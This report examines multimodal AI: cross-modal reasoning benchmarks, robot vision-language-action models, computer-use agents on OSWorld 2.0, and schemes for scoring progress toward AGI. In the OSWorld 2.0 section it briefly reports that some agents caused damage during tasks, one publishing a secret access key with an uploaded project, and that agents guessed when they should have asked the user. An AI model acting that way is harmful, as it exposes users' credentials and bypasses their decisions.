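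### Erin is bouncy

*Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four small open models, with between 5.6 and 8 billion parameters, could combine information from text, images and sound, as people do without much effort. Each condition had 1,000 artificial logic problems with four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 percent. A fact could appear as a written sentence, a synthetic voice or a simple labelled diagram, but the rules always appeared in writing. The facts were arbitrary, so the models could not answer from general knowledge.

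In one problem, each modality contributes a step in a chain: Erin is bouncy, bouncy Erin is bright, and bright Erin is friendly. The written rules include "Bouncy person is bright", "Bright person is friendly" and "Friendly person is purple", along with irrelevant ones about who is tasty, clean or curious. The model has to choose whether Erin is curious, tasty, purple or clean. It can reason as follows:

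1. Erin is bouncy, so she is bright.
2. She is bright, so she is friendly.
3. She is friendly, so she is purple.

Accuracy on such chains was 78.2 percent when the last fact was in the diagram, 77.9 percent when it was spoken and 83.2 percent when it was written. These were 7.8, 7.1 and 12.8 percentage points below the baselines. But in the baselines the models received only the decisive fact, for instance "Erin is friendly", and needed a single rule. The drop therefore combines the effects of splitting a chain across modalities and of making the problem longer. Testing the same chains in one modality would have separated the two.

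Another condition avoids this problem. Erin is clean only if she is friendly, purple and red, and the models received these three facts either all in the same modality or one in each modality. The table shows the four models' average accuracy for this and three other arrangements. The single-modality figures in the top two rows come from problems with only one decisive fact, while those in the bottom two come from problems with all the facts in that modality.

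| How the facts are spread over the modalities | All three modalities | Diagram only | Speech only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same fact in each | 90.7 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 96.4 |
| A different fact in each, any of which is enough | 98.7 | 86.0 | 83.9 | 97.0 |
| One decisive fact, with irrelevant facts in the others | 70.3 | 65.3 | 74.7 | 94.5 |
| Three facts, all of them needed | 52.0 | 73.2 | 82.4 | 94.6 |

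When all three facts were necessary, accuracy was well below that of the weakest single modality if the facts were split across modalities. Poor processing of sound or images can't explain this, because the models did better when all three facts came from diagrams. The drop varied a lot between models. Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 87.5 percent with diagrams to 49.9 percent with the mixture, while Phi-4 Multimodal fell only from 80.0 to 79.1 percent. Since one model of this size nearly avoids the loss, at least compared with diagrams, it is probably not inherent to multimodal systems in general.

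The models also handled conflicting inputs oddly. When each modality pointed to a different answer, Baichuan-Omni followed the diagram in 49 percent of cases, although diagrams were its weakest modality in four of the five other tests. Adding modalities could make a system less reliable if it does not favor the ones it handles best.

Wang and colleagues found two partial remedies. The models identified individual facts almost perfectly when that was their only task, so the researchers asked them to list the facts first and reason about them in a second step. This raised accuracy substantially. The original prompts had already encouraged step-by-step reasoning, so that general instruction was evidently not enough. The second remedy was to make the network spread its attention more evenly over the inputs in its first four layers. The same change in later layers had little effect.

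These remedies suggest that the failure lies in how the models combine what they perceive. Increasing their size doesn't seem to be enough to fix it. In *MIBench* (2026), another test of combining modalities, the Qwen2.5-VL family improved with size from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, but even the largest version scored below 50 percent on the harder combination tasks. All these models are much smaller or older than the best systems of late 2026, which may do better. Still, the results are a warning about the component reading, because they show that a developer can supply sight, hearing and language and still not have a system that uses them together.

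### Five levels of multimodal ability

A much larger project tried to rank whole models by how well their abilities support one another. Fei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On Path to Multimodal Generalist*, a different team from the one behind BriVL, introduced General-Level, a scale modelled on the levels of self-driving cars, and a collection of more than 700 tasks to go with it. They tested over 100 models and presented the results as a measure of progress toward AGI. The tasks cover both comprehension, such as answering a question about a film, and generation, such as producing a picture. In a talk of the same name, the first author, Fei (2025) of the National University of Singapore, explained the levels:

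| Level | What the model has to show | How it scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skill at one particular task | As the best specialist for that task |
| 2 | Many tasks in one model | Average over comprehension and generation |
| 3 | Synergy between tasks | Credit only where it beats the best specialist |
| 4 | Synergy between comprehension and generation | Harmonic mean of the two scores |
| 5 | Synergy that includes language | Credit for beating specialists at language tasks |

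The harmonic mean punishes imbalance. A model with 12 points for comprehension and 3 for generation has an ordinary average of 7.5, but a harmonic mean of

2 × 12 × 3 / (12 + 3) = 4.8.

If it cannot generate anything, the harmonic mean is zero, however well it understands what it sees.

No model reached Level 5. Few beat the specialists at all, and most could handle only one modality besides language. Synergy appeared strongest between images and video. Language helped with the other modalities, but none of them helped much with language. The controlled training experiments also support this pattern, which makes it more credible than it would be on General-Level's evidence alone.

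That evidence is indirect. Fei would like to show that a model trained on tasks A and B together does better than one trained on A alone and one trained on B alone. This is impractical for hundreds of tasks and a hundred models, so the scheme counts any win over a specialist as a sign of synergy. A general model might win simply because it is larger or had more data. It might also lose despite real synergy, because the specialist has usually been trained on that task's own training examples. Fei admits that such comparisons are never fair, though he considers them necessary. The levels therefore give some indication of which models cover many tasks well, but little evidence of why.

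The finding that no model had reached Level 5 dates from 2025 and does not cover models released since. Fei also attributed it to design, since most systems were built around a language model and drew their intelligence from it. He would prefer a system in which abilities transfer in every direction. Someone with a more practical definition of AGI, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, might not care where a model's intelligence came from, as long as it could do the work.

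### Seeing, producing and getting it right three times

Results for larger commercial models show that skill in one modality still does not reliably predict skill in another. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested models as agents, programs that use software tools to complete tasks. Its main score is the share of tasks that a model completed in all three attempts. On general tasks, which rely on text, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest in the main comparison with 70.8 percent, and GPT-5.4 came third. On tasks with visual perception and generation, GPT-5.4 scored highest with 25.7 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 came second.

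Requiring three successes makes the gap look larger than it would on a single attempt. If a model had the same chance p of completing every task on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, its score would be p³, and the two scores would correspond to success rates of about 89 and 64 percent per attempt. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a visual agent could be useful under supervision long before anyone would trust it to work alone. The two groups also contain different tasks, and the visual ones may be harder for people too, so Claw-Eval is not evidence that models fail at things people find easy.

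Most multimodal models also accept more modalities than they produce. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) gave five models prompts that called for particular kinds of output and checked which kinds appeared. If a user wants a drawing and a spoken explanation and gets only the drawing, the response has full precision, since it contains nothing unwanted, but a recall of 50 percent. Precision was close to 100 percent for every model. Recall was much lower:

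| Model | Share of the expected kinds of output that it produced (percent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 |

These figures measure only whether an output was present, not its quality. They also reflect commercial decisions as much as ability. Anthropic lists text as the only output of its models, so Claude could hardly have scored well. A company could raise its score by connecting a separate speech program, which would make the product more versatile without making the model more intelligent. A system could get full marks for sight and hearing on Hendrycks and colleagues' score and still do badly on this index.

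Newer versions have since replaced these models, and the figures describe the first half of 2026 better than the autumn.

### Mazes solved on film

Video generators suit a different kind of test, because nobody designed them to answer questions. In an earlier study, which Robert Geirhos describes in Kataoka and colleagues' white paper, he and his co-workers gave Google's Veo 3 an image and had it continue the scene as a video. The video then contains the answer to a visual problem. For a maze, it might show an object moving along the correct path. For segmentation, which means marking out the separate objects in a picture, it might show each object taking on its own colour.

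According to Geirhos, Veo 3 detected edges, segmented objects, located key points on them, sharpened blurred images, edited pictures and changed their style without task-specific training. It also showed what he calls early forms of visual reasoning, such as solving mazes and finding routes through networks of connected points. He says later studies confirmed and extended the findings in other video models, including open ones. He bases his forecast for video models on this range of abilities, which is impressive for a system that Google trained for entertainment.

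His account lists the tasks but not how often Veo 3 succeeded at them, and the rate matters a great deal. Imagine a model that solves a given maze in 20 percent of attempts. If it may try ten times and a researcher picks the best film, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent.

Claw-Eval counts a task as passed only if the model succeeds in all three attempts, so the same model would score 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. One good film shows that the ability exists in the model, but a robot finding its way out of a building would need to succeed every time.

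The claim "without task-specific training" is also open to doubt. A large collection of web video may well show people solving mazes and artists tracing outlines, so the model could have trained on relevant examples even though nobody selected them for that purpose. People learn from such examples too, which weakens the objection. A stricter test would use a type of puzzle invented after the training data were collected.

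Most of these tasks have one correct answer. Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University argues in the same white paper that general visual intelligence should also include invention, such as designing an object under practical constraints or proposing several different plans for a robot. She would judge a set of outputs by whether each makes sense, whether they differ in structure and not just in colour or wording, and whether they go beyond the training data. Her group found that, on small artificial tasks, models trained to predict several tokens together produced more varied and original solutions than models trained to predict one token at a time. The visual versions of these tests remain a proposal.

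### Where a visual ability comes from

When a multimodal model answers a hard question about a picture, researchers cannot tell from the test score whether it learned the necessary skill from images or from text. Kataoka and colleagues note that researchers struggle to separate the effects of image features, captions, training on instructions and the language model's own reasoning. The language model may contribute a great deal. Koepke and colleagues list several studies in which models trained only on text solved visual problems once someone had described the problems in words. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment in which text-only language models wrote code to draw pictures that were good enough to train a reasonable vision model. They also report that connecting a finished image encoder to a finished language model with a single linear layer can be enough to get good answers about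 photographs.

An obvious check is to ask the same questions without the pictures. Han and colleagues found that the wording of some benchmark questions gives away the answers. If a model scored 60 percent on four-choice questions with the pictures and 45 percent without them, 20 of its 35 points above guessing would not depend on the pictures. The other 15 would, but they wouldn't show where the model learned to use the pictures. For example, to tell from a photograph of a clock how long it is until noon, a model must see the hands and then subtract, and it probably learned subtraction from text.

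Visual training more plausibly explains Veo 3's performance on mazes than it explains a chatbot's answers, because a video generator learns mainly from moving pictures. But such systems also learn to follow written descriptions, and a component trained on text may help interpret the task. The experiment with blanked-out pictures avoided this uncertainty, but only a developer can repeat it for a frontier model, and it would have to pay for a second training run.

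## Systems that act: computer use and robots

Developers can treat action as another modality by encoding it as tokens. A network that predicts the next word can then also predict the next mouse click or robot arm movement. Such a system also has to deal with the results of its actions, because each one changes its next input.

Actions on a computer are simple to encode. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test by XLANG Lab and collaborators, gives a model a screenshot, and most of the models it tested respond with a line of code such as click(640, 360). The harness, the software around the model, carries out the click and takes another screenshot.

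A robot's movements are continuous, so they first have to be turned into a limited set of tokens. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, a Google DeepMind project, divided the range of each movement into 256 equal intervals, numbered from 0 to 255. In one of their examples the instruction is "I'm hungry". A control step works like this:

1. The model receives a camera image and the instruction as one sequence of vectors.
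2. It predicts a short plan, "pick rxbar chocolate", and then eight numbers: 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255.
3. Software decodes the numbers. The first is a flag for ending the task, the next three move the robot's hand along three axes, three more rotate it, and the last sets the gripper.
4. The arm moves, the camera takes a new picture and the loop starts again.

If a movement can range from −R to R, the number b stands for

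Δ = −R + (b + ½) × 2R / 256.

If R were 10 centimetres, 128 would mean 0.4 millimetres, or almost no movement, while 124 would mean −2.7 millimetres and 136 would mean 6.6. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran this loop one to three times a second, which is fast enough to pick up a chocolate bar but too slow to catch a moving one.

### One network for 604 tasks

DeepMind's Gato was the first big attempt to do all this with a single network. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters on 604 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. It could also caption pictures and hold a simple conversation. Its vocabulary used the numbers below 32,000 for pieces of words and the next 1,024 for levels of a continuous quantity, such as the torque on a joint. Most of the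 control data came from specialist programs that had each already mastered one environment, so Gato learned largely by imitating them.

The researchers scored each simulated control task on a scale from 0, for random actions, to 100, for the expert that Gato had imitated. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. That breadth is impressive, but half an expert's score is a lenient standard. Gato reached the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari reached it in 44. That network could spend all its capacity and training on Atari, so the comparison doesn't show whether Gato lacked capacity or training.

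To measure transfer, Reed and colleagues held back four tasks, trained smaller versions of Gato on different data, and then gave each version a few demonstrations of the new tasks. Earlier training on only images and text helped with collecting apples in a three-dimensional world, where the views look fairly natural. It made no difference to balancing a pole on a cart, and it made a simulated assembly task harder to learn. In an Atari boxing game, a network with no earlier training did best. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared framework. Gato's results support the component reading, since one network can hold many skills, but they give little evidence that the skills strengthen one another.

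### What robots learned from the web

A year later, Google researchers started from models that had already learned a great deal from the web. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) connected image encoders to the company's language model PaLM. A robot told that somebody has spilled a drink should find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the person and put it down. PaLM-E generated such plans one step at a time, receiving a new image after each step, and separate programs turned the steps into movements.

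In a simulated block-stacking environment, the researchers gave PaLM-E only 320 examples of each of two planning tasks. It succeeded in 31 and 33 percent of cases when trained on that robot's data alone, and in 74 and 75 percent when also trained on web images, text and data from other robots. Because the researchers added all the extra data at once, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the web. Another version, with an encoder that divides a scene into three-dimensional objects, reached 82.5 and 76.2 percent without the extra data, so a better description of the scene may help as much as a lot more data.

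Multimodal training also interfered with PaLM-E's ability to generate language. The model's smallest version lost 87.3 percent of its performance, but the largest lost only 3.9 percent.

RT-2 predicted movements directly, without the separate programs. In about 6,000 trials, Brohan and colleagues compared it with RT-1, a much smaller model trained on the same robot data. The two did about equally well on familiar tasks, but RT-2 succeeded about twice as often with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. Its best version succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1 on instructions that relied on knowledge absent from the robot data, such as moving an apple to the number 3.

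RT-2's size could explain some of this, but the researchers also compared different ways of training a network with 5 billion parameters. It performed very badly when trained only on robot data and much better when trained on web data first. Keeping web data during robot training improved it further. This is good evidence of cross-modal transfer, although a network of that size may need more data, of any kind, than 13 robots had collected in an office kitchen.

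Web data helped RT-2 choose what to pick up. The model could put a strawberry in the bowl with the other fruit, for example, although no robot had demonstrated this. But Brohan and colleagues stress that RT-2 learned no new motions from the web.

### Unfamiliar homes, objects and tasks

Models like RT-2 are called vision-language-action models, and many companies now build them. Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up, designed its model π0.5 to work in homes that were not in its training data. It could do various tasks there, such as cleaning up a kitchen or bedroom, though the company said it did not always succeed on the first attempt.

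Physical Intelligence makes a bigger claim for the successor it announced in April 2026. *π0.7* (2026) reports "the first signs of compositional generalization", meaning that the model recombines skills from different tasks to solve a new one. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, a two-armed industrial robot running π0.7 folded T-shirts with 80 percent success, although the company had no folding data for that robot. This matched experienced human operators trying the task on the same robot for the first time, but they worked by remote control, which is a much lower standard than folding a shirt by hand.

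A robot's success can also depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. One of the company's researchers, quoted in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup*, said that an early experiment with an air fryer succeeded 5 percent of the time, then 95 percent after about half an hour of work on the instructions. The model evidently already had the skill, but someone buying a household robot would not expect to have to refine the instructions to get it to work.

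Google DeepMind was unusually frank about the limits of Gemini Robotics 2 in the figures reported by Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*. A humanoid robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92 percent of attempts but installed one in only 36 percent. It closed a rubbish bag in 44 percent of attempts, sealed a ziplock bag in 40 percent and used a dustpan successfully in 32 percent. All five figures are multiples of 4, which would fit 25 trials per task. If so, 36 percent means nine successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 55 percent. In November, Parada (2026) introduced a newer version in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calling it the company's most capable model of this type.

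Researchers outside Physical Intelligence have tested π0.5 in simulation, where they can repeat a task exactly. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) compared it with other models after giving each the same small amount of training, 50 demonstrations, on two benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboCasa. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tried it on tasks it had not trained on. The developers of three newer systems, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), *Qwen-VLA* (2026) and *OpenRUA* (2026), also published results from simulation:

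| System | Test | Success (percent) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO, after 50 demonstrations | 96.9 | Outside researchers |
| π0.5 | RoboCasa, after 50 demonstrations | 41.4 | Outside researchers |
| π0.5 | Tasks absent from training | 24.0 | Outside researchers |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RoboCasa365, average of all tasks | 57.4 | Its developers |
| Qwen-VLA | Following directions in new environments, two benchmarks | 57.5 and 59.6 | Its developers |
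| OpenRUA | RoboCasa365, new multi-step tasks only | 28.1 | Its developers |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The results for π0.5 are more comparable, and they show that a model can nearly master one benchmark yet fail more than half the time on another after the same training. Even among tasks it had trained on, its success rate in *Embodied Interpretability* ranged from 100 percent for taking meat off a grill to zero for placing cups or fitting an object onto a square peg. The outside tests aren't entirely impartial, since *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* used π0.5 as a baseline for its own model, which scored higher.

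### How much robots have practised

Zhao Deli of DAMO Academy blamed a shortage of data when he spoke in Shanghai. According to 智东西, he estimated that 100,000 hours of robot data was impressive in 2025 and that people were discussing several hundred thousand in 2026, but that this was still far too little to train a robot model to the level of GPT-3.5. Published figures are in the same range. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), from the company Robbyant, used about 20,000 hours from nine types of two-armed robot, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* used over 100,000.

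A rough calculation shows how this compares with text. At five control steps a second and eight numbers per step, 100,000 hours contain

100,000 × 3,600 × 5 × 8 = 1.44 × 10¹⁰

action tokens, about one seven-hundredth of the 10¹³ text tokens in Yann LeCun's estimate. People wrote that text for other reasons, while somebody usually has to produce robot data on purpose, often by steering an arm by hand. At 2,000 working hours a year, 100,000 hours would take fifty people a year. A large company could pay for a hundred times as much, so money may limit the supply more than any law of nature does.

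The four-year-old in LeCun's comparison has been awake for 16,000 hours, and Xiaomi's robot model learned from six times as many. Robbyant's model still received another 130 demonstrations of each task before its main test, whereas most four-year-olds can learn to put a cup in a box with fewer. The child's hours are more varied, and the child chooses what to try next. This supports Zhang Xiangyu's view that the way models learn matters more than the kind of data they receive.

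Simulation makes it easier to give robots practice. Reed and colleagues had 387,000 successful block-stacking attempts from a simulator and only about 15,000 from the real robot. But a robot trained in simulation learns the simulator's version of friction and contact, which is a bigger problem for cloth or dough than for plastic blocks.

Video covers far more of ordinary life than either, but it doesn't record how hard a hand squeezed or which motor commands would reproduce the movement. Developers are trying to get around this. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence published work on how robot models become able to learn from videos of people as the models grow. *RobotWorld* (2026) describes world-action models, which predict both what the camera will see next and what the robot should do. In principle, these models could learn the first from ordinary video and need the scarcer robot data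 only for the second. In the experiments by Tong and colleagues, a useful data mixture contained as little as 1 percent navigation data, which gives some reason to expect this to work, at least for finding a route.

*OpenRUA* avoids the problem by using no learned robot model. Its agent writes a program to control the robot, watches what happens and revises the program. It completed 26.3 percent of multi-step tasks of the kinds in the benchmark's training data and 28.1 percent of new kinds, so novelty made no noticeable difference. A learned model, RLDX-1, completed 21.3 percent of the familiar kinds and did worse on the new ones. These results make Qiu Xipeng's proposal in Shanghai, to develop coding models first as a route to multimodal ones, look more plausible, although the agent still failed at nearly three quarters of its tasks.

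### An afternoon of office work

A developer can run thousands of virtual machines at once, so AI systems have plenty of environments to practice computer use in. This makes computer use a good place to look for weaknesses that more data on physical movement wouldn't fix.

*OSWorld 2.0* consists of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expenses claim by reading the company's instructions, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and looking up an employee's details in an old report. While it works, a new email may arrive that changes what it should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, it should ask the user before submitting.

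Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the June 2026 paper, completed 20.6 percent of the tasks and scored 54.8 percent under partial credit. The average task has about 27 checkpoints, so an agent that passes 26 of them and then submits the wrong amount gets 96 percent in partial credit and nothing for completion. On the older OSWorld tasks, which take a person about two minutes each, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 percent.

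OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, but this is a partial-credit score, so it can't be compared with 20.6 percent or used to work out how many tasks Astra finished. An agent could score 74 percent by passing 20 of 27 checkpoints in every task and completing none, or by completing 74 percent of the tasks and doing nothing in the others. It is more reasonable to compare Astra's score with Opus 4.8's 54.8 percent, but the harness can also affect scores. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, lets an agent run shell commands directly as well as click and type, while most of the official comparison runs didn't allow direct shell commands.

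Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt and completed 20.6 percent of tasks. That is roughly $350 per completed task, so a person would often be cheaper at these prices. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

The agents usually failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, or did not check the result, rather than because they couldn't click a button or write code. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort recovering from and fixing errors. Some agents also did damage while completing their tasks. One uploaded a project successfully but published a secret access key with it.

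Vision mattered less than the term "multimodal agent" suggests. GPT-5.5 spent 78 percent of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files instead of operating the screen as a person would. That is sensible, but a good computer-use score may therefore reflect programming skill more than vision. Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between the two approaches and completed more tasks, though the paper warns against concluding that the split caused the better result.

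### Have robots answered the embodiment objection?

Benjamin Spiegel argued that combining models of language, vision and action would fail in the near term because physical data are too scarce and physical problems are hard to express in symbols. The robot results weaken this argument but do not refute it. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) calls a task grounded only when the words in an instruction are linked to the right things and conditions around the robot. RT-2 met that standard for the strawberry and the bowl, using tokens throughout, and *OpenRUA* restated some household tasks as computer programs. But both depend on basic movements that someone supplied, and scores were low on the tasks with dustpans and light bulbs, which need the kind of skill that Spiegel thought words and pictures would not provide.

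Paolo and colleagues had a different complaint: large models are static and do not learn from what they do. Physical Intelligence has started to address this. In November 2025 it described a way to improve a robot model by reinforcement learning from its own experience, and in March 2026 it described a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes. This is closer to what Paolo and colleagues wanted, but a robot that improves in rounds of training is still some way from one that learns from a mistake the same day.

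Advocates of embodiment also make a stronger claim, that a system must act to become generally intelligent. RT-2 and PaLM-E showed that knowledge from text and images improves robots, but they did not test the reverse, whether learning to act improves a model's general intelligence. A fair test would train two models on the same text and images, give one real robot data and the other the same data with the actions scrambled, and then compare them on problems unrelated to robots.

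*Unlocking the Power of Large Multimodal Models for Robot Learning* (Ding, 2026) treats adding actions to multimodal models as the first of three stages toward "embodied AGI", followed by learning from human movement and controlling a whole body. It lists safety and reliability in unfamiliar conditions among the open problems. Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skill out of their definition of AGI, so a robot's trouble with a dustpan doesn't matter under that definition. The agent that forgot a constraint halfway through an expenses claim is harder to dismiss, because almost any definition of human cognition includes keeping track of what one is doing.

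## Measuring breadth against human abilities, and the 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

Psychologists judge general ability by testing memory, reasoning, vocabulary and speed separately, and people who do well on one usually do fairly well on the others. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues applied this method to AI systems. Their scores show how much sight and hearing can add to a measure of generality, and how much the result depends on how the points are combined. Eleven months later, two of the industry's best-known executives announced that AGI had arrived or practically arrived, without specifying a definition.

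### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues score a system on ten equally weighted abilities, and a system that scored 100 percent would count as AGI. For each ability, they describe tasks that test narrower skills. To test visual reasoning, a grader might show the system several flat patterns and ask which one cannot fold into a cube. To test musical judgment, the grader might play two notes and ask which is higher. These tasks are examples rather than a fixed exam. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available, so two graders may arrive at different scores.

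They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, and found progress in seven of the ten abilities:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
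| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 30 |

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Most people can easily do tasks that require this, such as recalling an address that someone mentioned earlier in the day or summarising the end of a story they read yesterday. Developers get around the problem by giving a model a long transcript of past work or letting it search files. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is.

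A workaround should arguably count. A system that finds yesterday's story in a file and summarises it correctly has done what the grader asked, and many people rely on a diary. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that long transcripts take a lot of computing power to process, can overload a model's attention, and stop working when a task depends on days or weeks of experience. This is a claim about performance, so tests can check it. OSWorld 2.0 gives it some support, since some agents forgot a constraint partway through an office task.

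### The share that comes from seeing and hearing

Visual processing accounts for 4 of the 30 points that separate the two models and auditory processing for 6, together a third of the gap. GPT-5 also gained two points in working memory, one for holding images and one for linking information across modalities, so multimodal abilities arguably account for 12 points in all.

These points came from a few skills. GPT-5 earned all 4 points for transcribing speech and 2 of 3 for its own voice, but none for telling rhythms apart or judging music. It earned half the points for interpreting pictures and video and two thirds of the points for producing them. It earned none for visual reasoning, such as mentally rotating a shape, or for finding a path through a maze.

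The figure of a third depends partly on the decision to give every ability the same weight. Suppose a grader counted sight and hearing as one ability, perception, and gave each of the resulting nine abilities a ninth of the total. With each ability marked out of 100, and GPT-5's perception set at 50, the average of its 40 for sight and 60 for hearing, the totals become

GPT-4: (80 + 60 + 40 + 0 + 20 + 0 + 40 + 0 + 30) / 9 = 270 / 9 = 30.0

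GPT-5's average score across the nine abilities is (90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 50 + 30) / 9 = 520 / 9 = 57.8.

Perception now accounts for a fifth of the marks gained (50 of 250), although neither model has changed. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

The component reading is true by design here. A text-only system loses the 20 points for visual and auditory processing and 8 of the 10 for working memory, so it cannot score above 72 percent. Its real limit is lower, because some other memory and speed tasks also need images or sound. The table does not support the training reading, however, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4 in many ways besides its use of images, and 18 of its 30 extra points came from knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning.

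A mathematician blind from birth could not score 100 percent, because she would lose 10 points for visual processing and 4 for visual working memory. Few people would doubt that she is generally intelligent, so a full score can't be a requirement for general intelligence, though it may be good evidence of it.

### What a single zero does

When graders add up points, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area. Take two systems with two abilities each, one scoring 50 and 50, the other 90 and 10. Their arithmetic means are the same:

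(50 + 50) / 2 = 50 and (90 + 10) / 2 = 50.

Their geometric means, which multiply the scores and take the root, are not:

√(50 × 50) = 50 and √(90 × 10) = 30.

The harmonic mean, which General-Level used to punish imbalance in multimodal models, gives the second system only 18. All three are cases of one formula,

M_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n]^(1/p),

where s₁ to s_n are the scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, letting p approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and setting p to −1 gives the harmonic mean. Fourati calculates M_p for the whole range from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7 percent by this method. GPT-5 falls to 24 percent, from a starting total of 58, a point above the one in the table.

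The size of that fall depends on how one handles a zero, because any geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, in effect one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent. A floor of 1 percent of full marks would give 39 percent. GPT-5's low result is mostly due to its zero for memory. Its other nine abilities have an arithmetic mean of 64 percent and a geometric mean of 59 percent, which indicates that those scores are not very uneven.

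Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30 percent for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be only 3 points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55 percent. Giving GPT-5 perfect vision instead would raise the geometric mean only to about 17 percent. On this measure, a developer who wanted to get closer to AGI in 2025 should have worked on memory before vision.

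Fourati supports GPT-5's score of 24 percent by noting that it is closer than 58 to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles, where versions of the model scored 10 and 18 percent. This is weak evidence, since percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance. The general principle is sounder than the exact number. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that a system with a total of 90 percent and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

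### Using human tests on machines

A short test can reveal a lot about a person because human abilities are correlated. Someone who solves ten unfamiliar puzzles will probably solve the eleventh, and is likely to have a decent memory too. A grader cannot assume this about a machine that gets full marks in mathematics and none for remembering what happened the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the problem by testing narrow abilities separately, but even a narrow test can mislead, because a model may solve a puzzle only after its developer trained it on that puzzle or a very similar one. They therefore advise graders to reword questions and check whether the model still answers correctly.

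There is also some evidence of general ability in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research in which a variety of capabilities rose together with the computation used in initial training. So larger models tend to be better than smaller ones at many things, though any particular model may still be better at some than at others.

Another objection is that the same answer can come from different processes. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describe an experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people from photographs without. The pigeons could also sort pictures they had never seen, but few would conclude that they could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent study, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human judges, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory,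 people tended to withhold judgment while the models still gave confident ratings.

The news study suggests that a difference in process can change what a system does, and that a test that records only the final rating may miss the difference. This is a reason to test machines in conditions that would seem unnecessary to test in people, such as with important information removed, but a weaker reason to reject human tests altogether.

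The scores are also out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so 57 percent is a poor guide to models released since. Fourati applied the stricter averages to 17 benchmarks for several models from late 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and again found that models with similar ordinary averages could differ sharply in how evenly they scored across benchmarks. But those benchmarks don't correspond to the ten abilities, so the results can't replace the missing scores.

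### Levels instead of a total

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, first published in 2023, separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. A chess program may beat every human player and still have no breadth. The paper ranks performance against percentiles of people, so the question becomes which level a system has reached rather than whether it is AGI.

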